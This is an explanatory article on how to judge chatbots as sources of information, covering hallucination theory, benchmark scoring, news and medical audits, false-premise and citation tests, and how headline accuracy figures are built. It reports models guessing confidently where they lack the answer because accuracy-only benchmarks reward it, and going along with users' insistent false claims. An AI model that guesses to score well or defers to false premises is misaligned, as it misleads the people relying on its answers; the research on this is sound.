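# How to judge whether a large language model is a reliable source of information

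## What it means for a chatbot to be reliable

A large language model is reliable as a source of information to the extent that readers can depend on the factual statements it generates. The model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built on such a model, and it can often search the web as well. People ask chatbots about medicines, tenancy law, historical dates and last night's election results, and the answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong. Readers who don't already know the answer need some other way to judge it, and most of the available methods make sense only to someone who understands how the chatbot produced it.

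### How a chatbot produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

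The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This text consists only of examples of how people write. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, points out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that the text has no labels marking which statements are true. Later stages, called post-training, push the model towards replies that are helpful and correct.

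When a chatbot answers from memory, it relies on patterns learned during training. Thousands of pages give Albert Einstein's birthday, so the right date gets a high probability. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the same computation still assigns probabilities to dates such as 3 July and 15 June, because dates often follow the words "was born on".

When a chatbot searches the web, it retrieves pages and gives the model text from them along with the question, and the model generates a reply from both. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may search automatically, depending on the question, or the user can select a search. Users can tell that a search took place when the reply cites web sources. Searching matters most for events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. It gives the model better material,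 but the model still generates the reply token by token, and the reply can differ from the page it cites. The page itself may also be wrong. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists paywalls, technical faults and site owners' restrictions among the reasons a search can miss the information it needs.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. A model without the date should have abstained, either by declining to answer or by saying it did not know.

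### Why errors arise even from error-free text

Some hallucinations start when models repeat mistakes from the internet, but the same researchers showed that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. They published the full argument in *Nature*.

OpenAI's article uses pet photographs as an analogy. A computer trained on millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" can learn to sort new ones, because cats and dogs look different. If the photographs are labelled with the pets' birthdays instead, no amount of computing power will let it work out a new pet's birthday, because nothing in a photograph shows when the animal was born. Similarly, a language model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns in text, but it can't work out birthdays, or many other facts about particular people and places, that way.

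Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, formalize this by relating how a model generates statements to how well it can classify them. They consider a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training source and half random but plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used to classify these by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and as an error otherwise. They proved that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least about twice its rate of misclassification on this set. Models rarely misspell words because correct spellings are easy to distinguish from incorrect ones. But if the training text never mentions a stranger's birthday, a model has no way to distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones, so a model that states such birthdays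 anyway will get some wrong.

How many false ones depends on how much the training text leaves out, which sounds impossible to measure. A statistical trick that goes back to Alan Turing gets round the difficulty. Suppose a body of text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty concern celebrities, each of whom comes up several times, and 20 concern people who appear just once, in an obituary perhaps. Those 20 are one-off facts. Their share of the sample, 20%, is a good estimate of the chance that the next birthday drawn from the same source will belong to somebody the text has not mentioned at all. A botanist reasons in the same way: if a fifth of the specimens in the bag are the only ones of their species, the next plant has a fair chance of being a new species. For people the text never mentioned, a model that names a date will be wrong 364 times in 365. Hence the result, for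 a model fresh from pretraining:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once}$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a model's training data, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The errors are mostly about facts missing from the data, and the share of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how many are missing.

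Country capitals, by contrast, each appear many times in the training text, so the one-off share is zero and the inequality sets no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but this doesn't follow from the inequality, which sets no maximum error rate. For example, books and articles are mentioned repeatedly on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so few references to them should be one-offs, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how models store such information, just as models miscount the letters in a word partly because they process tokens rather than letters. A model is more likely to be right about an often-repeated fact than a rare one, but repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy.

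### How far the result reaches

The "at least roughly" in the inequality hides three correction terms. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem reads, with probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate of false statements, sr is the one-off share, $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is nearly 12 points with a million examples and half a point with a billion. So with a 20% one-off share and a billion examples, the rate of false statements is at least about 19% minus δ.

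The symbol δ stands for the gap between the total probability the model gives to its own high-probability replies and the total those same replies have in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because the model can lower its training loss by correcting this kind of mismatch. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, and the theorem permits this because such a model differs so much from its training text that its δ is very large. Post-training can move a model partway toward this by teaching it to abstain when it has little information. For this reason, OpenAI's article lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception. The theorem covers a model answering from memory after pretraining alone, so the 20% figure is not a forecast for a finished chatbot with a search engine.

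The setting is also simplified. Each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the others. Real facts can be related, so a model can do better than chance by, for example, guessing a person's nationality from their surname or their age from their job title. The questions also come from the same distribution as the training text, but real users may ask about obscure matters far more often than the text mentions them, which would increase errors.

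Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relation experimentally. They trained very simple language models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of records appearing only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The increase was predicted, but it was only half as steep as the short form of the inequality suggests, probably because the short form leaves out the mismatch between model and text, which grew along with the share of one-off records. They then used this mismatch to reduce hallucination. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about facts it has learned well, cut hallucination by up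 to 40% without loss of accuracy.

An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, left open the possibility that enough training text could eliminate hallucination, because the error rate it guaranteed shrank as the text grew unless one added a further assumption. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ruled this out within the same framework by showing that once a model gives some probability to statements outside its training data, hallucination follows with high probability, and more data alone will not remove it. A model that only repeated its training sentences would avoid the problem, but it would be a poor chatbot. The framework ignores the user's question and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it describes the pressure on a model to hallucinate more accurately than it describes any product.

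### Why models guess when they could abstain

Finished chatbots often fail to abstain when they lack the answer, even though abstaining avoids errors and post-training can teach it. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the way developers score their models.

Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, report accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so guessing is never worse than abstaining and is occasionally better. If the question is a stranger's birthday, a guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses when unsure will have higher accuracy than one that has the same information but abstains, and it will look like the better model on a leaderboard. Taking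 a point off for each wrong answer would change the calculation, but of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

They also ran two of OpenAI's older models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
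| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy across all questions, but when it gave an answer, that answer was correct only about one time in five, compared with more than two in five for GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to make a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. The two models had about the same stock of facts, but o4-mini had been more likely to answer when it lacked the relevant one.

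This shows that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing. It does not show how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from that reward, because the link between leaderboards and model behaviour rests on a plausible account of how companies choose between models, not on a measurement. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have seen such choices from the inside, but they also have a stake in how outsiders judge them.) Either way, a chatbot will tend to give a specific, unhesitating answer whether or not its training text settles the question.

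### What "reliable" runs together

The two OpenAI models show that "reliable" has more than one meaning. Someone who calls a chatbot reliable may mean that its answers are mostly true, that it abstains when it should, that its citations support its claims, that it gives the same answer each time, or that its information is current. A chatbot can have any of these qualities and lack another.

Suppose a town elects a new mayor in October. One chatbot relies only on training data that ends that spring, so it names the old mayor every time. Its answers are consistent but out of date. A second searches the web and correctly names the new mayor, but it cites the council's page on refuse collection, which doesn't support the answer. A third names the new mayor on Monday and a defeated candidate on Tuesday. A fourth says it has no information on the town's politics, which doesn't mislead users but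 doesn't help them either.

The same separation appears in real products. The start-up Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, checked the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results, for 4,326 searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% with the model Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify through the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has "serious holes". Language models graded the answers, although Oumi corrected its estimates using a hand check of the graders' accuracy. Even if the exact percentages are wrong, accuracy and citation support need separate checks.

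There is also evidence that a model can have usable internal information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it confidently. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten small open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model produced a word, they compared the scores of its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an abstention. In every model, the difference between these scores distinguished the two kinds of question well above chance, so the model's internal state did contain information about which questions had no answer. Yet the opening for an answer still scored higher on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% between models. These models are far smaller than the ones behind the best-known chatbots, so the percentages will not carry over.

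*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures stability by running each task several times. A system that succeeds in a fraction $p$ of the runs scores $(2p-1)^2$ on that task, which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two chatbots that are both right 50% of the time can therefore score differently. One that answers the same half of the questions correctly on every run scores 1, while one that has an even chance on each question scores 0. A user can learn which topics to avoid with the first but not with the second.

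Rabanser and colleagues borrowed this approach from aviation and nuclear engineering and applied it to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as managing a database. Across 15 models, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their definition of reliability excludes accuracy, which makes sense for an engineer who wants to study the two separately. But a person looking for facts needs a definition that includes accuracy, because a chatbot that names the wrong capital of Australia every time could otherwise count as reliable.

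### Reliable at what?

A chatbot is much more likely to get an obscure person's birthday wrong than a country's capital, so "is this chatbot reliable?" has no general answer. The question can only be answered for a specific system and a specific class of questions, such as a chatbot with search on answering questions about the dosage of common medicines, or the same chatbot with search off answering questions about the lives of minor painters. Switching search on or off, or moving to a new version of the model, makes it a different system for this purpose, even if the chatbot's name stays the same.

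One correct answer is weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a chatbot gets 95% or 60% of a certain class of questions right. One correct answer raises the probability of the higher figure from 50% to only 61%, because a chatbot with 60% accuracy would usually have got that question right too. One wrong answer lowers it from 50% to 11%. A wrong answer is therefore stronger evidence than a correct one in this example, but neither is much evidence about a different class of questions. If a chatbot correctly names the capital of France, that is little evidence that it will be right about a great-grandfather's regiment.

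Other checks, such as asking again or following a citation, are also useful only to the extent that true answers pass them more often than false ones do. Asking three times can expose an invented birthday, because the chatbot may give three different dates. Both checks can be almost useless against a popular misconception, because the chatbot may repeat the error every time and link to a page that states it.

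## Which questions chatbots are likely to get wrong

A reader can partly judge from the question alone how likely a chatbot is to get it wrong. The risk is higher when the question is about an obscure subject, a recent event, or a rule that varies by place or date, or when the web holds little material in the question's language. It is also higher when the question contains a mistake or leaves out something the answer depends on.

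### Obscure subjects

The result about one-off facts predicts that chatbots will make errors on topics the training text says little about. Measurements on finished models mostly support this, but the size of the effect depends a lot on how researchers ask the questions.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without web search on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it usually answered four questions about it correctly: two wordings, each in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). They also tested whether the model had stored the fact, by giving it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and having it continue the text. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of those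 from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it knew 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Its failures on rare facts were therefore mostly failures to retrieve facts it had stored.

Some chatbots can generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, often called "thinking". This raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones, which still left a gap of 12.5 points between the two. Even the rare facts in this test came from Wikipedia articles, so chatbots presumably do worse on people and places that don't have one.

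Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on still more obscure facts, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some of the hardest ask for a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could not reliably answer these for researchers whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. In another of Li's examples, from May 2024, GPT-4o correctly described Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. A model can therefore get the outline of an answer right and make up the details, and a fact that is too obscure for one model may not be for another.

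Accuracy depends less on how well documented a subject is when the model chooses which facts to state. An open request lets it leave out facts it lacks, while a specific question such as "What year did it open?" may require one of them. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they could about a subject, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. For GPT-5.4, 76% of statements about the least documented subjects were supported, compared with 79% for the best documented. The model mainly gave less of the available information about the obscure subjects. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V3.2, at 51% against 63%. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checked encyclopedia articles written by GPT-5-mini, reports that only 1.2% of statements were false for subjects that Wikipedia covers and 0.6% for subjects it doesn't. But the share that could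 not be verified rose from 30.5% to 41.8%, so the low rates of false statements are only partly reassuring.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked the models about 100 subjects that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the International Airport of Andorra, and told them to return an empty list for anything unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 still invented facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A reader who misremembers a name may therefore get a description of something that doesn't exist.

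Chatbots make fewer mistakes about famous subjects, but they still make some. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, gave correct answers for 5% of the least-viewed subjects and 52% of the most-viewed. Current chatbots do far better, but they still failed on some questions about famous subjects in the test by Calderon and colleagues.

### Recent events

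A model's memory contains nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, so an answer about last night's news depends on search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how well this works. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they used a model to turn the top stories from six regional BBC News services into 150 multiple-choice questions, which they gave to six chatbots with search switched on. This produced 12,600 responses to 2,100 questions. The questions covered details such as the host city of a round of peace talks or the number of detainees moved from Syria to Iraq.

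Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. With search off, chatbots still got 51–61% of the US and Canadian questions right, because many of the stories continued older ones. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. A chatbot that hasn't searched can therefore give a plausible and sometimes correct answer about today's news.

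Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the search had failed to find enough relevant material. In another 32.7%, the chatbot had answered from a different source on the same topic, with different details. For example, a chatbot asked about a country's total imports might accurately report a figure from a page on its crude oil imports. Misreading the right source accounted for only 3.3%. The sorting is rough, since all three models agreed on only 54.5% of the cases, but the gap between search failures and reading failures is too large for this to change which is more common. A "wrong" answer was one that differed from the BBC's article, so some would have satisfied a reader who had no particular article in mind.

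Chatbots will probably score below 95% on questions that people type themselves. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, although the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. The BBC is also easier to find than most news outlets, but it restricts automated copying of its pages, which puts companies that respect the restrictions at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Flash came first, but it also wrote the questions, so its lead of less than a percentage point over Grok 4 means little. The researchers did not have time to put the same questions to people, so there is no human score for comparison. The results are for the chatbots of February 2026, and the companies have since released newer models.

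### Rules that vary by place or date

Questions about rules invite the same confusion between neighbouring sources, because a page about the right rule in the wrong country can seem relevant in a search. For example, in September 2023 Wales lowered its default speed limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 miles per hour, while England kept 30. Much of the writing about British speed limits describes England or predates the change. The answer repeated most often in the training text may therefore be wrong for a driver in Cardiff, even though repetition makes models accurate on country capitals.

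The evidence on questions whose answers depend on place or date consists more of individual cases than of error rates. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a British study, describes a single conversation that included advice to call both a partial US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. In the news audit, 1.5% of errors involved a lost or misapplied qualifier, such as the difference between a proposed measure and an enacted one. Another 1.8% came from confused dates, and Suzgun and colleagues think this understates the problem, because a chatbot that answers from a different source has often mixed up dates too. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has also found chatbots giving outdated answers and UK-wide answers. Naming the place and date in the question removes the ambiguity, though the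 search may still find the wrong page.

### Languages with little indexed material

In the news audit, every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi. The average Hindi score was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the chatbots made errors on about 16% of Hindi questions and 5–8% of the others, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers. Scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of the English score, so the chatbots were not generally much worse in languages other than English.

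The chatbots read and wrote Hindi well but often lacked the Hindi article that a question was based on. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners come from India, and the BBC Hindi story gave 7%. The search found an English-language shipping site that put the share at 10–12%, and the chatbot answered 10%. Chatbots from all four companies made similar errors by using English sources in place of Hindi ones. English Wikipedia was the most frequently cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet.

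Two features of the audit probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made the searches favour English pages. BBC Hindi also carried more stories on local affairs, transport and education, subjects on which chatbots did worse in every region. But chatbots still did worse in Hindi when the researchers compared only education stories. It helps to ask how much of the relevant information exists only in the local language, since a Hindi question about the World Cup final is much safer than one about a village council.

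### Questions that contain a mistake

Some questions rest on a false premise, which is an untrue assumption built into the question. Annotators judged that about a quarter of the questions in a collection from a Reddit forum did so. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that the small models it tested answered such questions as fluently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound helped only a little. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.84.

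Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle false premises by changing one detail in each of their questions about the news. For instance, a BBC article had reported an estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative programme for government. The estimate came from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. The researchers put 100 such questions to each of four chatbots, which had scored 88–96% on the unaltered versions.

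| | Pointed out the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5's 19% accuracy is close to the 17% expected from random guessing among six options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed more false premises than Grok 4 but answered fewer questions correctly. A model got credit for noticing if it flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning, while accuracy depended only on its final choice. Claude often flagged the false detail but then failed to find the true fact, or chose a wrong option anyway. Grok often found the right option by searching, even when it did not flag the error in its reasoning.

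The answer format may have widened the gap. Every question included the option "insufficient information to answer", which the researchers treat in places as the correct response. A model could therefore explain that the 53% came from a different organisation, choose 53% and be marked wrong. That reply would help a reader more than the correct option alone, because it exposes the mistake in the question. The test was also small, entirely in English and deliberately misleading, so 19% isn't an estimate of how GPT-5 handled ordinary mistakes.

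Chatbots are also more likely to leave a false claim unchallenged when the user is insistent about it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of insistence. The least insistent might ask "does vitamin C cure colds?", while the most insistent might demand an article, with references, proving that it does. Models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average across the levels, and 37–70% at the highest level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2–11 points, but it also made the replies more decisive, including the wrong ones. Models wrote most of these queries, so real users may phrase things differently. Even so, it takes little effort to ask whether a claim is true before asking why it is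 true or for help in arguing it.

A mistake in a question does the most harm when the model can use it to produce an answer. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported details to school arithmetic problems. When a question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42, although the original problem gave no price. The four models tested flagged unsupported details 8–30 percentage points less often when the details were useful for the calculation. These were small models, and a person might also accept the price as an assumption the questioner was entitled to make. Even so, a reader who misremembers a figure and asks for a calculation shouldn't count on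 the chatbot to point out the error.

### Citations in the question

Readers sometimes attach a source to a claim, as in "according to a 2019 article in *The Lancet*". Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real and made-up citations, and the same claims without citations. Another model judged whether each reply was factually wrong.

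Adding a made-up citation to false claims lowered the rate of wrong replies for three models, by 13.9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and an amount in between for GPT 5.4 mini. The rate rose by up to 4.6 points for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini, and hardly changed for DeepSeek V3.2. Adding a made-up citation to true claims raised the rate for all seven models. GPT 5.4 mini's went from 17.6% to 37.3%. The three models that improved on false claims had the largest increases on true ones, which suggests that the citation made them more inclined to reject any claim it accompanied, and no better at telling true from false. The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference.

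*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with older models, found the opposite effect on false claims. GPT-4o mini's rate of hallucinated replies rose from 24% to 61–64% when a made-up citation accompanied the claim. The size of the increase is uncertain because the model that judged those replies had scored only 75% on a test of spotting hallucinations. Neither experiment's judge could look up whether a source existed. A reader can't predict how a citation will affect a particular chatbot, so it is simpler to ask about the claim without one.

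### Questions that leave something out

In a medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots identified relevant conditions far less often than the chatbots did when given the full case. Doctors wrote ten case descriptions, including one of a sudden severe headache, and agreed on what the patient should do. Given the full text, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. The researchers then asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves as the patient. Those using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one.

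The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, and an incomplete description was often part of the reason. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Many people then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of those conditions were correct.

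A fuller description would not have prevented every error. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. These models already had medical knowledge, but a chatbot also needs information about the person asking. Kisha Davis, a family physician quoted in Consumer Reports' *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?*, points out that a chatbot lacks a person's medical conditions and family history, so advice drawn from a sound study may not apply to them. Advice may also not apply when a tax question omits the asker's country or a question about a boiler omits the model number. People often leave out a detail because they don't realise it matters, so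 it can help to ask the chatbot what other information would affect its answer.

### Six questions, from low to high risk

The studies above used different questions and models, so their percentages can't be compared directly, and the order below is a judgement. It applies to chatbots with search switched on. Risk here means the chance of a wrong answer, regardless of how serious the consequences would be.

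1. "When did the First World War begin?" Thousands of pages give the date, and it doesn't vary with the reader's location or change over time.
2. "Who won yesterday's general election in Canada?" The model's memory can't contain the result, but every major news outlet reports it and the answer is short. With search off, this would be one of the riskiest questions on the list.
3. "What is the speed limit in a built-up area?" The subject is familiar, but the answer depends on a country that the question doesn't name, and older pages may give a limit that no longer applies. Adding "in Wales, today" makes it much safer.
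4. "What year did the museum in my town open?", with the museum's name. Few pages are likely to mention the date, and no amount of reasoning can work it out from other facts. A search could also land on a museum with a similar name. If the museum has a good website, the risk falls sharply.
5. "I've had a terrible headache since this morning. What's causing it?" The answer may depend on how suddenly the pain began, the person's age, their other symptoms and what medicines they take. The chatbot may suggest several causes and leave the reader to choose between them.
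6. "How many people died when the footbridge collapsed yesterday?", asked in Hindi about a small town where officials had closed the bridge and nobody was hurt. The event is recent and local, any reports may exist only in Hindi, and the question assumes deaths that never happened. "What happened to the footbridge yesterday?" would at least remove the false premise.

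## What published accuracy figures measure

Published accuracy figures for the same model can differ widely. GPT-5 answered 85% of questions correctly in the news audit described above, but 39% on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. In the first test the model could search the web and choose from a list of options, while in the second it had to answer specialist questions from memory. A headline such as "AI chatbots wrong 45% of the time" means little until the reader knows who chose the questions, whether search was on, what counted as an error, how the testers scored abstentions and which version of the model they tested.

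### The study behind the 45% figure

The 45% comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and journalists then rated 2,709 of them without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

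They rated each answer on five criteria: whether its facts and quotations were accurate, whether its sources supported its claims, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant that the cited source lacked, and whether it gave enough context for a non-expert. On each criterion an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

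The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%, and some answers had more than one problem. A sourcing issue could be a link to a page that didn't contain the claim, or no link at all, so an answer could be entirely true and still count towards the 45%.

The table below gives the results for each chatbot. Its factual accuracy and context columns come from the study's published counts. The accuracy column leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

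| Share of answers with a significant issue | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall figure but the fewest serious factual errors. Adding misquotations brings all four chatbots to between 18% and 22%, because Gemini misquoted people more often than the others did. The overall ranking was almost no help in judging which chatbot got its facts right, though it would have been useful to someone who planned to follow the links.

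Some of the errors were factual. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in an answer to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot included the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Perplexity described surrogacy as prohibited under Czech law, which doesn't regulate it.

The same 2,709 ratings can produce very different accuracy figures, depending on how strict the definition of an acceptable answer is:

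| Definition of an acceptable answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No issue of any kind, however small | 19% |
| Facts completely accurate | 50% |
| No significant issue on any criterion | 55% |
| Facts accurate, or with only minor errors | 81% |

A journalist could correctly write "four in five AI answers have problems" from the first row and "AI gets the news broadly right four times in five" from the last, and both statements would be consistent with the 45% figure.

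### How the design affected the result

The choice of questions also affected the figure. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions like the second would have produced a much lower overall figure from the same chatbots. The organisers started from common searches and kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered, rather than choosing questions to make the chatbots fail. But 30 questions about one spring's news can't represent everything people ask, such as questions about recipes, history homework or tax.

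Each question also began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The broadcasters wanted to see how chatbots treated their journalism, and they didn't mark answers down for using other sources. But most people don't ask for a particular broadcaster, and the instruction may have led chatbots to cite one more often than they otherwise would. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by citing a satirical Radio France segment as though it were news, and its link led to a video from *The Telegraph*.

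The judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the same report recommends giving them more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the chatbots' names kept the judges from favouring one product, but they could still have judged all of them too harshly. However, the project teams rechecked every significant issue for evidence, and many of the published examples, such as the wrong pope, don't depend on judgement.

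### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Abstentions hardly mattered in the EBU study, because the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. On other tests, abstentions can determine which model ranks first. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that counts them separately.

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on a language model wrote them from authoritative sources and removed any ambiguous questions. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they also tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. One requires the heat content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. A model that scores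 low on this test could therefore still score high on everyday questions.

The models get no web search. Before each question, an instruction tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then puts each reply into one of four groups. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three main measures are:

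$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

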